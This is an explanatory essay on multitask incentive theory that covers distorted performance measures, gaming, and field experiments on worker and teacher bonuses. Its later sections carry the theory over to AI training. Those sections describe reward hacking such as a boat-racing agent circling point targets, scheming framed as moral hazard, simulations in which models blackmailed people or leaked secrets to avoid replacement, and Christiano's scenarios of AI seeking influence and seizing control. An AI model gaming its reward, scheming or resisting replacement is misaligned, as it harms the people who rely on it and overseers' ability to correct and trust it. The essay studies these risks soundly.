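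The patent example gives the same answer if we treat each state as a separate activity. Then f = (10, 5) and g = (5, 10), so cos θ = 100/125 = 0.8. The share is 0.8² = 0.64, which equals 20/31.25.

More data reduces a measure's noise but not its distortion. An undistorted measure with rσ² = |g|² achieves half of the first-best surplus, and averaging four independent readings raises its share to 80%. A noiseless measure at an angle of 45° to the true objective also achieves half, but more data does not raise its share.

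A small b may reflect only the units of the measure rather than a weak incentive. Without noise, Gibbons writes the optimal rate as b* = (|f|/|g|) × cos θ, which separates scale (|f|/|g|) from alignment (cos θ). b therefore shows how strong an incentive is only when compared with |f|/|g|, the right rate for a perfectly aligned measure of the same scale.

Kaarbøe and Olsen find that, with noise held fixed, the optimal reward rate b* first rises and then falls as |g|, the measure's responsiveness to effort, increases. When the measure barely responds to effort, a strong reward exposes the agent to a lot of risk and produces little extra work. A more responsive measure justifies a stronger reward until |g| reaches σ√r. Beyond that point, the principal can get the effort it wants with a lower rate.

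The evidence for the noise term is weak. The usual test is whether firms offer less incentive pay where the environment is more uncertain, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds no convincing evidence that they do. Gibbons considers alignment more important than noise. Kaarbøe and Olsen say Baker's framework may explain why employers sometimes give little weight to measures with very little noise. For example, an employer can record hours at a desk almost perfectly, but paying for them mainly encourages people to sit at their desks.

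### When a strong reward is worse than none

In an extreme form of distortion, which Feltham and Xie called window dressing, an activity raises the measure but does nothing for the principal. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) repeats a report that AT&T rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that their programs were longer than necessary.

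The following example uses invented numbers that do not come from these papers. Let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). The first activity is real work, and the second is pure gaming, which raises the measure twice as fast as real work does. There is no noise. The agent chooses a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b, so the principal receives b units of value, and the agent's effort costs ½b² + ½(2b)² = 2.5b². Hence

surplus = b − 2.5b²

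| Contract | Real work, a₁ | Gaming, a₂ | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reward, b = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| First best | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The angle between f and g is about 63°, so cos²θ is 0.2 and the best reward achieves a fifth of the first-best surplus. Any b above 0.4 is worse than a fixed wage that produces no work.

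Setting b = 1 produces the first-best amount of real work, but it also produces 2 units of gaming. A principal who looked only at real work might well choose this rate, because each unit of real work adds 1 to both the measure and the true objective. The agent's effort costs 2.5 in total, and the agent will not take the job unless pay covers it, so the principal spends 2.5 to obtain work worth 1. Thiele makes the general point that the principal ends up rewarding the worthless activity and has to compensate the agent for the burden of doing it.

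In this model, the surplus always returns to zero when b is twice its best value, so a principal who is unsure how easy the measure is to game has a reason to set b too low rather than too high. Setting b to 0.04, a fifth of its best value, still yields a surplus of 0.036, while setting it to five times its best value yields a loss of 1.5.

The true objective never falls in this example, since real work keeps rising with b. The whole loss comes from the cost of gaming. The same rise and fall appears in AI training when a KL penalty replaces the cost of effort. This penalty grows as a model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model.

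Gaming can also harm the principal directly. Gibbons recalls that Sears, an American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Californian officials prepared to close the company's repair business in the state. Sears abolished the commission in 1992. If each unit of gaming in the numerical example did 1 unit of damage, f would be (1, −1) and f·g would be 1 − 2 = −1. Any positive b would then lower both the true objective and the surplus.

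These calculations assume that the principal can recover the agent's expected bonus by reducing the fixed wage, even if that means the agent pays for the job. Thiele assumes that the agent cannot pay the principal, and finds that the best bonus is half as large. In the example above, b falls to 0.1 and the principal's profit is 0.05. At b = 0.2, the rate that maximises the combined surplus, the agent would keep all of that surplus and the principal would earn nothing.

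### How this differs from effort substitution

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewarding one activity reduces another because the two compete for the agent's time and energy. Without that competition or noise, their formula sets b equal to the full value of the measured activity. The gaming example has no such competition, no noise and no risk aversion, but the best reward is only a fifth of the value of real work because the same rate pays for both real work and gaming.

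Gibbons describes two simple ways a measure can go wrong. In one, both activities are valuable but the measure records only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). In the other, only the first activity is valuable but both raise the measure, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is 45° in both cases, and the best contract achieves half of the first-best surplus.

The best rewards nevertheless differ. In the first case b* = 1, the full value of the measured activity. The agent does no unmeasured work, but weakening the reward would not change that. In the second case, which matches the teaching and drill example from Holmström's lecture, b* = ½, because a stronger reward pays for too much drill. The angle therefore determines how much a measure is worth, but not by itself how strongly to reward it. A strong reward can still be right when a measure leaves something out, provided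 the reward does not displace the missing work, but the reward should be weaker if agents can raise the measure by worthless means.

The result that the share equals cos²θ holds only when the activities are independent and equally costly. Budde gives an example in which they are complements. Only the first activity is directly valuable, both raise the measure equally, and the cost of effort is a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂. The angle is 45°, which would suggest a share of one half, but the best contract achieves three quarters. Some work on the second activity is useful because it makes the first one easier. Even a principal who could choose the agent's actions directly would ask for half as much of the second activity as of the first, so rewarding both equally distorts effort less than the angle suggests.

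If the last term of the cost is +a₁a₂ instead, the activities are substitutes. The second activity is now worthless and makes the first harder, and the best contract achieves only a third of the first-best surplus. The measure and the true objective are the same in both versions, so a principal cannot judge a measure without knowing something about the agent's costs.

Budde also shows that a distorted measure can be better than an undistorted one. He compares the distorted measure in his example of complements with one that records only the valuable activity and has the same ratio of |g|² to noise variance. The undistorted measure is better if the agent is not very risk averse, but the distorted one is better if the agent's risk aversion, r, exceeds 2. Because each activity makes the other easier, the agent responds strongly to a reward for both, and the principal can get useful effort with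 less risk to the agent.

Kaarbøe and Olsen find that distortion in the rewarded measure can be an advantage when the agent already has career reasons to favour one part of the job. Suppose that quantity and quality are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), that effort again costs ½|a|², and that concern for reputation already leads the agent to supply 1 unit of effort on quality and none on quantity. A bonus on an undistorted measure, g = (1, 1), raises effort on both and yields a surplus of at most 0.75. A bonus on quantity alone, g = (1, 0), with b = 1 leads the agent to supply 1 unit of each, which is the first best, with a surplus of 1. Leaving quality out of the measure is better here because concern for reputation already motivates enough effort on quality.

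These models give employers reason to be wary of rewarding a measure that workers can raise in many ways. Prendergast (1999), a survey of research on incentives, uses the work of Holmström, Milgrom and Baker to predict that employers will avoid explicit pay for performance in jobs that give workers many opportunities to shift effort between activities. In complex jobs, employers would therefore usually rely on fixed pay or a supervisor's judgement.

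## Do people shift effort as these models predict?

The models predict how agents will respond to a reward and how strong a reward principals will offer. In the 1999 survey, Prendergast found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that employers design contracts as the theory predicts. Economists also still knew little about how employers motivate workers whose output is hard to measure, which is what the models were built to explain.

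Effort substitution is hard to test because researchers have to measure work that the employer does not, without the workers finding out. If the workers knew, they might protect quality for fear of being caught.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues solved this problem in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015) by hiring secret inspectors. They ran nine sessions at five firms in Fujian between 2009 and 2012, with 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packing clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it and kept no record of who had made which unit. The secret inspectors checked every unit and noted who had made it.

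After a baseline round, half of the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped conditions.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter, and it raised the defect rate by 72.4%. The simple averages show a smaller rise in defects of about a third, from 1.2% with the encouraging letter to 1.6% with the bonus, against 0.9% in the baseline round. The 72.4% figure comes from a regression that compares each worker with themselves and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to 1% is a change of 11.5,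 while going from 1% to 2% is a change of only 0.7, so the estimate depends heavily on how many hours had any defects. Hong and colleagues report that other adjustments, and the plain defect rate, give similar results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Speed alone does not seem to explain the extra defects. The encouraging letter raised output by 9.4% over the baseline, and the same regression shows no increase in defects. Workers could evidently work somewhat faster without making more mistakes, although the bonus sped them up even more.

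The bonus may still have been worthwhile. If each unit can have only one defect, the simple averages imply that an hour that produced 100 units, 1.2 of them defective, would produce about 116 with the bonus, 1.9 of them defective. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm gains unless a defective unit costs it over 20 times what a good one is worth. Such a high cost seems unlikely for a clock but less unlikely for an alarm.

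Most of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage. With the bonus, their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The theory can explain this, because workers on a piece rate have already shifted effort towards quantity and may have little left to shift. However, the firms had chosen the base pay, and the two groups did different jobs in different factories, so the contrast could have another cause. If the theory is right, finding no harm to quality after adding a bonus to an existing piece rate is weak evidence that piece rates are harmless, because the original piece rate may have already lowered quality.

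Workers seem to take more care over unrewarded work when others can trace it to them. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List found no trade-off in tasks where managers could observe the quality of the work. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees worked faster, and the quality of their recommendations, which the editor could link to them, did not decline. Their reports to authors, which were anonymous, became slightly shorter.

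Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* describes a company that began to pay its windscreen installers for each windscreen they fitted. Productivity rose by over 40% within a year, but installation quality fell. Hong and colleagues say that Dumont and co-authors' study of Quebec physicians whose pay scheme changed gives some support to the theory. But Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that performance pay in American managed health care had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of quality.

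### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India

Two large randomised trials of paying teachers by exam results reached different conclusions. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In a randomly chosen half, a charity gave teachers prizes, such as suits and tea sets, if their school did well on district exams in 1998 and 1999. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won one. The prize formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam, to discourage teachers from letting weak pupils drop out.

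By the second year, the schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on this formula. For comparison, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Glewwe and colleagues calculated how much of the gain came from higher attendance at the exam and how much from better answers:

- The share of pupils taking the exam rose by 7 percentage points. An absent pupil counted as about 13 points out of 100, while the average score was 38, so each extra pupil who took the exam added about 25 points, or 2.06 standard deviations. Seven per cent of that is 0.144.
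- Among pupils who took the exam, scores rose by 0.136 standard deviations. About 59% of pupils took it, which gives a contribution of 0.080.

About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to take the exam. Head teachers also reported more preparation sessions. The estimated effect in the second year was close to zero on a separate exam that carried no prizes and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework, and just as many pupils dropped out. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain in broader learning.

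The Kenyan teachers found ways to raise the proxy with little effort, but Glewwe and colleagues saw no sign that they neglected other work to do so. This fits Baker's model of a distorted measure better than Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which tasks compete for the agent's time. The trial also shows why researchers should not rely on agents' own accounts of their effort. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said that they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils' reports of homework did not differ from those of pupils at other schools.

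Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found broader gains in a trial at 300 government schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. Teachers could earn individual bonuses in 100 schools and bonuses based on their school's average in another 100. The remaining 100 schools were the comparison group. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in maths and language scores, above a threshold of 5% in the first year. The designers aimed for an average bonus of about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. In the earlier working paper, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) reported gains on both textbook-style questions and unfamiliar ones designed to test understanding.

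If teachers had simply moved effort from science to maths and language, science scores should have fallen. Muralidharan and Sundararaman offer two reasons why a bonus might do little harm in India. First, many teachers were doing little teaching, so they could respond to the bonus by using idle time. An earlier national study had found that a quarter were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonus did not reduce absence, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively. Second, exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may differ little from good teaching. In the notation used here, drill and good teaching would then have similar f's, so a shift towards drill would do little harm.

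The subjects may also be complements, because one teacher usually taught a class every subject, and preparing a lesson in one may make the next easier to prepare. C₁₂ would then be negative, and a bonus for maths would lead teachers to work more on science.

Science scores could rise even if the teacher worked less on science, because pupils who read better can learn more from a science textbook. Suppose each extra unit of effort on language displaces a quarter of a unit of effort on science, but the improvement in reading raises science scores as much as half a unit of effort on science would. Science scores then rise by the equivalent of a quarter of a unit. Better results in an unrewarded subject therefore do not prove that the two tasks are complements for the teacher. Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that exam technique learned for the rewarded subjects may have raised scores in the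 others, because some of the questions were multiple choice.

The Indian bonus was also harder to game than the Kenyan prizes. Every pupil's improvement counted towards it, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and outside teams ran the tests and supervised the marking. Individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses, although the difference was marginally significant. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers may look for low-effort ways to raise scores when rewards are weak and shared across a school, but may change how they teach when rewards are strong and individual. Neither trial varied the design enough to test this.

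American results are less encouraging. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite randomised trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay for teachers had no effect on learning. In Kentucky, Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but much smaller gains on another test.

### Outright manipulation

Jacob and Levitt (2003), whose results Glewwe and colleagues summarise, estimated that 4–5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes tests were introduced. One sign of cheating is a suspicious run of questions that every pupil in a class answers correctly. Glewwe and colleagues found few such runs in Kenya, but this method can miss teachers who alter answers less systematically. Teachers at one school in the programme had also colluded with exam monitors.

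Some manipulation is legal. According to another study that Glewwe and colleagues cite, school districts in Virginia inflated scores by serving lunches with more calories on the days of important tests. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools improved their place in a magazine's rankings. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise the median admission test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to inflate employment figures. American hospitals that received public report cards sought out healthier patients and avoided sicker ones. As in Baker's model, they could do this because they knew more about their patients than the people who compiled the report cards did.

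### A laboratory test of distortion

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how well a proxy matches the true objective, because nobody knows the f's exactly. *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020), a preliminary paper, describes an experiment in which the researcher chose the f's. In it, 88 students at an American university each picked two numbers between 0 and 60 to represent their effort on two activities. A computer played the principal and paid them according to a proxy. The angle between the proxy and the true objective was 17.1° for half of the students and 70.8° for the rest.

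Each student played 16 rounds at the best rate for their own angle and 16 at the best rate for the other angle. The best rate is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it was about 2.9 times as high for the small angle as for the large one. For half of the rounds, the rate was therefore too low for students with the well-aligned proxy and too high for students with the badly aligned one.

In the previous section's model without noise, a rate x times the best rate yields 2x − x² times the best surplus. The weak reward should therefore yield 57% of the best surplus, and the strong reward should produce a loss 2.6 times as large as the best surplus.

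The students changed their effort on both activities in the predicted direction, and the average amounts were close to the predictions. In one condition, the estimated effort on an activity was 17.9, compared with a prediction of 16.4. The wrong rate reduced the principal's profit in both groups, and by more with the badly aligned proxy, but both reductions were smaller than the theory predicted. Students with the weak reward worked harder than the reward justified, and those with the strong reward raised the proxy by less than predicted.

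The experiment shows that people will pursue a distorted proxy when they know exactly how it works. The students could use an on-screen calculator to see the cost and pay for any choice, which few workers can do. Effort on one activity did not change the cost of the other, so the experiment tests distortion but not effort substitution.

### Evidence on incentive strength

There is good evidence that people shift effort in the direction these models predict. They do more of what raises their pay, often by methods that add little to the true objective. Whether unrewarded work suffers depends on the setting, as the substitutes and complements condition implies, though researchers have rarely measured C₁₂ itself.

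The predictions about the best b have had much weaker tests. Finding the best rate would require trying several rates and putting a value on the unmeasured work. The Indian trial used a single rate, which the designers set so that the expected cost would match that of giving schools an extra teacher or a cash grant for materials. The bonuses raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for the extra resources, and cost about 25% less. This is good evidence for choosing the bonus over those alternatives, but it does not show whether 250 or 1,000 rupees per point would have worked better than 500. Hong and colleagues did not examine whether their bonus was profitable.

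The choice of pay scheme may also affect workers in a way these models leave out. *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2015) describes an experiment suggesting that piece rates may do better than other schemes even when a job has several tasks. The proposed explanation is that workers are unsure how well the employer can monitor them, and take a piece-rate offer as a sign that the employer monitors well. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and co-authors in which workers on piece rates produced better-quality work than workers on a flat wage.

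Data on firms' actual contracts are hard to interpret because employers tend to avoid bonuses where they expect serious gaming or neglect. Suppose that a bonus would cut unmeasured work by 5% in half of all jobs and by 40% in the other half, and that employers offer bonuses only in the first half. A researcher studying the workers with bonuses would find a loss of 5%, even though bonuses in all jobs would cause an average loss of 22.5%. Employers who pay by results may also inspect quality more closely, which further reduces the observed loss. Experiments avoid part of this problem, but researchers also choose their settings. Hong and colleagues deliberately picked jobs with little inspection, while the designers of the Indian bonus tried to make it hard to game. A firm that sees little gaming among its salespeople therefore has weak grounds for expecting the same from its researchers or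 nurses if it moves them from a fixed wage to a strong bonus.

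## Does the principal-agent model fit the training of an AI system?

The people in these studies changed their behaviour because of pay. An AI system isn't paid, but training it on a score can similarly shift its behaviour towards whatever raises the score. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain this by comparing a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. One of their examples is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. The developers rewarded it for points and expected it to race, but it learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the course.

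### Gaps in contracts and reward functions

A complete contract would set out what the agent receives for every action in every situation. In practice, nobody can write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons:

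- People can't foresee every situation.
- Working out and describing the situations takes effort, so lawyers and developers both stop at some point.
- Some terms are unworkable. A court can't enforce a term about something nobody can verify, and a developer can't use a reward that no known method can teach a system to follow.
- People may leave a gap on purpose because they will know more later. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it or let a judge settle the point, and a developer can revise the reward.
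- One party to a contract may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something valuable. This parallel is the weakest, since nobody bargains with a system over its reward. The nearest equivalents are a developer who hides some information from a system so that it learns better, and a future system that withholds information to stop people from changing its reward.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

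Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that a worker arrives with their own interests, while a developer chooses the system's goal, so a conflict arises only when the chosen reward differs from what people want. They call a system weakly strategic if it does well by its own reward even where this reduces value for people, as the boat-racing system did. A strongly strategic system would also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. They considered their ideas about such systems speculative.

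Holmström and Milgrom's lesson about measurable tasks has been applied to weakly strategic systems. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic to flow by accommodating other drivers. The reward for speed may therefore need to be weaker than the developer would otherwise choose.

They also adapt the idea of renting or selling the job to the agent. A system that labels photographs on a social network could earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue as well as for its labels. An offensive label would then lower its reward, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But one label has almost no effect on revenue, so this reward would be very noisy.

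### Which parts of the model have a counterpart?

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the principal-agent comparison to language models. It defines the contract as an action and a reward. The action is a set of probabilities over the model's possible answers, and the user sees only the answer it produces. The table extends the comparison to the rest of the economic model.

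| Economic model | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Principal | The developer, or sometimes the user |
| Agent | The AI system, or the training process that shapes it |
| Effort, a | The system's behaviour, such as its answers and use of tools |
| Proxy | The score from a program or reward model |
| Incentive strength, b | The weight of the score relative to any penalty in training |
| Cost of effort | A KL penalty, or a limit on length or computing time |
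| Fixed wage | None |
| Option to refuse the job | None |
| Aversion to income risk | None |

Employers use a fixed wage to persuade workers to take a job, but a developer does not need to persuade an AI system to be trained. In standard training methods, adding the same number to every score, the equivalent of a fixed wage, does not change what the system learns on average. Stanczak and colleagues treat a model that fails to learn the desired behaviour as having rejected the contract. Unlike a worker, however, the model cannot take another job, and the developer can change the settings and train it again.

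The developer also doesn't have to compensate the system for an uncertain score. This removes the risk premium, ½rσ²b², which is the main reason for a weak reward in models with one activity. Noise still makes training slower and less reliable, but a developer choosing between a noisy measure and a distorted one has more reason than an employer to accept the noise.

The developer also does not reimburse the system for its effort. In the earlier example of pure gaming, the whole loss came from paying for worthless effort. Worthless behaviour by an AI system wastes computing time, but to cause a larger loss it must also have some other effect, such as doing harm or crowding out something useful, as padding does in an answer of limited length.

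### What can a developer do that an employer can't?

A developer can train copies of an AI system on different rewards and compare the results, but an employer can't copy a teacher and pay each copy differently. Comparing the AI copies would show how much unrewarded work each reward displaces, provided that someone can judge that work. The developer can also repeat a test thousands of times, restore an earlier version or retrain a system that behaves badly.

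A developer can also record everything a system writes and every tool it uses. In Holmström's 1979 model, a principal who sees the agent's action can penalise the wrong one. With an AI system, the developer may see the action but be unable to tell whether it was the right one. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that monitoring is impractical if it takes longer than the task. It adds that developers can read a system's internal numbers but struggle to interpret them, and that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

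Employers have an advantage too, because human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot ignores it because the reward function does not include vases. The person walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. The person's contract works because law and custom supply the missing terms. Language models know more about custom than this robot does, because they absorb many signals about norms from their training data, as Stanczak and colleagues note. But they may still break a norm they know when doing so earns a higher score.

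### Does a trained system want reward?

The agent in the economic models wants money and chooses accordingly. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained system need not want reward in this way. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which train a system by making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

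In Turner's example, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The system was not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen thoughts about it. If the system later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

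One reply is that training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it above all.

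Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay. He expects a system that understands the world well to score higher by choosing whatever earns reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour seeking reward. In his view, this advantage disappears only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice.

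Suppose the reward and the intended task match in 98 of every 100 training cases. A system that seeks reward and a system that does the task score equally in those 98, but the reward-seeking system scores higher in the other 2, so training has some tendency to produce reward-seeking. However, training could also teach the trick that works in those 2 cases without changing what the system does elsewhere. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, noted that regularisation, a technique that discourages overly complex solutions, could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

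Turner had not analysed language models, which have learned from text about reward before this kind of training begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Most examples of reward hacking don't show whether a system was seeking reward. The boat-racing system could have circled the targets because it was pursuing points, or because points had strengthened a habit of circling.

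### Which results carry over?

Distortion can arise even if the system does not want reward. In the earlier model, a worker chooses a = b × g because this maximises pay minus the cost of effort, b(g·a) − ½|a|². A training program that repeatedly adjusts a system's behaviour to increase the same expression reaches the same point.

In the gaming example, g was (1, 2), so gaming raised the proxy twice as fast as real work. Suppose b = 1, the system starts with neither behaviour, and each round of training closes half of the remaining gap to (1, 2). Its behaviour is (0.5, 1) after one round, (0.75, 1.5) after two and (0.875, 1.75) after three, and it approaches (1, 2). In the limit, the system games the measure as much as a self-interested worker would, although nothing in the calculation represents a desire for reward. Stopping after one round has the same effect as setting b to ½.

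Baker's result about private knowledge carries over too. If a system's inputs differ between valuable ideas and those that are merely easy to patent, training can teach it to respond differently to each. Effort substitution carries over where two behaviours compete for something limited, though a model does not get tired. Like a worker who does useful work without a bonus, a language model may have good habits from earlier training, and a strong reward for something else can displace them.

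A worker can predict that a trick will be rewarded before trying it, but this kind of training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. If a system uses a trick in 1 answer out of 10,000, a run of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of not including it, while a run of a million should include about 100 examples. A flaw in the reward may therefore do no harm until the system has trained for long enough or become capable enough to find it.

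Other results require an agent that anticipates its reward. A salesperson who delays a sale to earn next month's bonus has to know about the bonus. Workers can also respond as soon as an employer announces a new pay scheme, whereas a new reward function has no effect until a training program uses it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strongly strategic system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that it is well aligned, because a badly aligned system loses more when people overrule it. This test works only if the system anticipates the loss. They also note that a system could exploit the test by asking for input only where it already agrees with people.

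### Do language models respond to stated incentives?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether models follow stated payoffs. The test is a game based on Holmström's theory of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

Each of two players has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. A player can answer a simple question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to learn which of the other player's options is unsafe and then post a warning. In the main test of incentives, a script controlled the partner, so that the team succeeded if the model paid for the information and failed if it answered the question instead. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. A selfish player should therefore pay only if

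α > 0.35 + k

If k is 0.10, incurring it lowers the model's payoff by 0.45, including the lost reward. With a 40% share, the model still loses 0.05 overall, although the team as a whole gains 0.55.

Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three models paid when their share was close to the selfish threshold.

| Model | Paying loses 0.05 | Paying makes no difference | Paying gains 0.05 |
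|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The share at which each model began to pay most of the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.030 for Opus and 0.024 for Nemotron. Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, paid more than half of the time at every share and cost. Fable paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying was a loss. Every model identified the better-paying choice at least 99.7% of the time, so poor arithmetic does not explain these choices. In their written reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other player.

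Opus also follows the theory less closely than it appears to in the table. It paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying meant a loss, but in 14.8% of those where the loss was only 0.05. It must therefore have paid more often at some of the larger losses, which is the opposite of what a selfish player would do.

The models behaved differently without a scripted partner. In that version, a selfish player whose partner pays should stop paying once the cost, k, exceeds 0.15, but the two players do better if both pay than if neither does as long as k is below 0.30. At k = 0.30, Sol still paid 70% of the time and Opus 45.6%. Fable had almost always paid in the scripted test, but here it paid only 5.6% of the time at k = 0.15.

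Some models can therefore follow a stated incentive very precisely, but this varies by model and situation. The payoffs in this test were numbers in a prompt, and training did not reward the models for their choices. A model that follows the numbers may just be carrying out its instructions, so the experiment does not show that it wants the payoff.

Malenfant also used the game's score to improve the models' instructions over repeated rounds. Muse reviewed its own past games and proposed changes, and the optimiser kept those that scored well. Its team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions told Muse to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which had always been the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. With its original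 instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time with the pattern removed and 100% with it reversed. The shortcut did no harm while the pattern held, because the team did succeed, so the score could not show that the instructions would fail elsewhere.

### When one model delegates to another

A supervising model may divide a job among several other models and combine their answers. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should treat this as a principal-agent problem. The supervisor does not have access to everything the other models have processed, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it checked every step itself, there would be little reason to delegate.

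Rauba and colleagues use principal-agent theory to classify scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. A system that secretly acts against the principal now is a case of moral hazard. A system that behaves well to win trust, and plans to misuse that trust later, is a case of adverse selection, in which the agent hides what it is like before the principal hires it, as a used-car seller might conceal a fault before a sale. They acknowledge that it's unclear what counts as a contract with a language model, and suggest treating public release as the moment of hiring.

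The comparison is most useful where the models' goals conflict. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The simulations show that conflicts can arise, but not how common they are in ordinary delegated work. A supervisor can also receive a bad answer because another model misread a document or left something out by mistake. Better incentives would not fix such mistakes, and it is unclear what would count as a bonus for a language model.

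### Does agency theory suggest that AI will be dangerous?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how society might gradually lose control by optimising proxies. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crime, but less well for helping the voter decide wisely or actually preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies. Police might then reduce complaints by suppressing them and creating a false sense of security. People would correct such problems at first, but the systems would eventually become too complex for them to manage.

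Christiano's *What failure looks like* also describes a more sudden danger. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because good performance helps them gain it. They could behave well until a crisis gave them a chance to take control.

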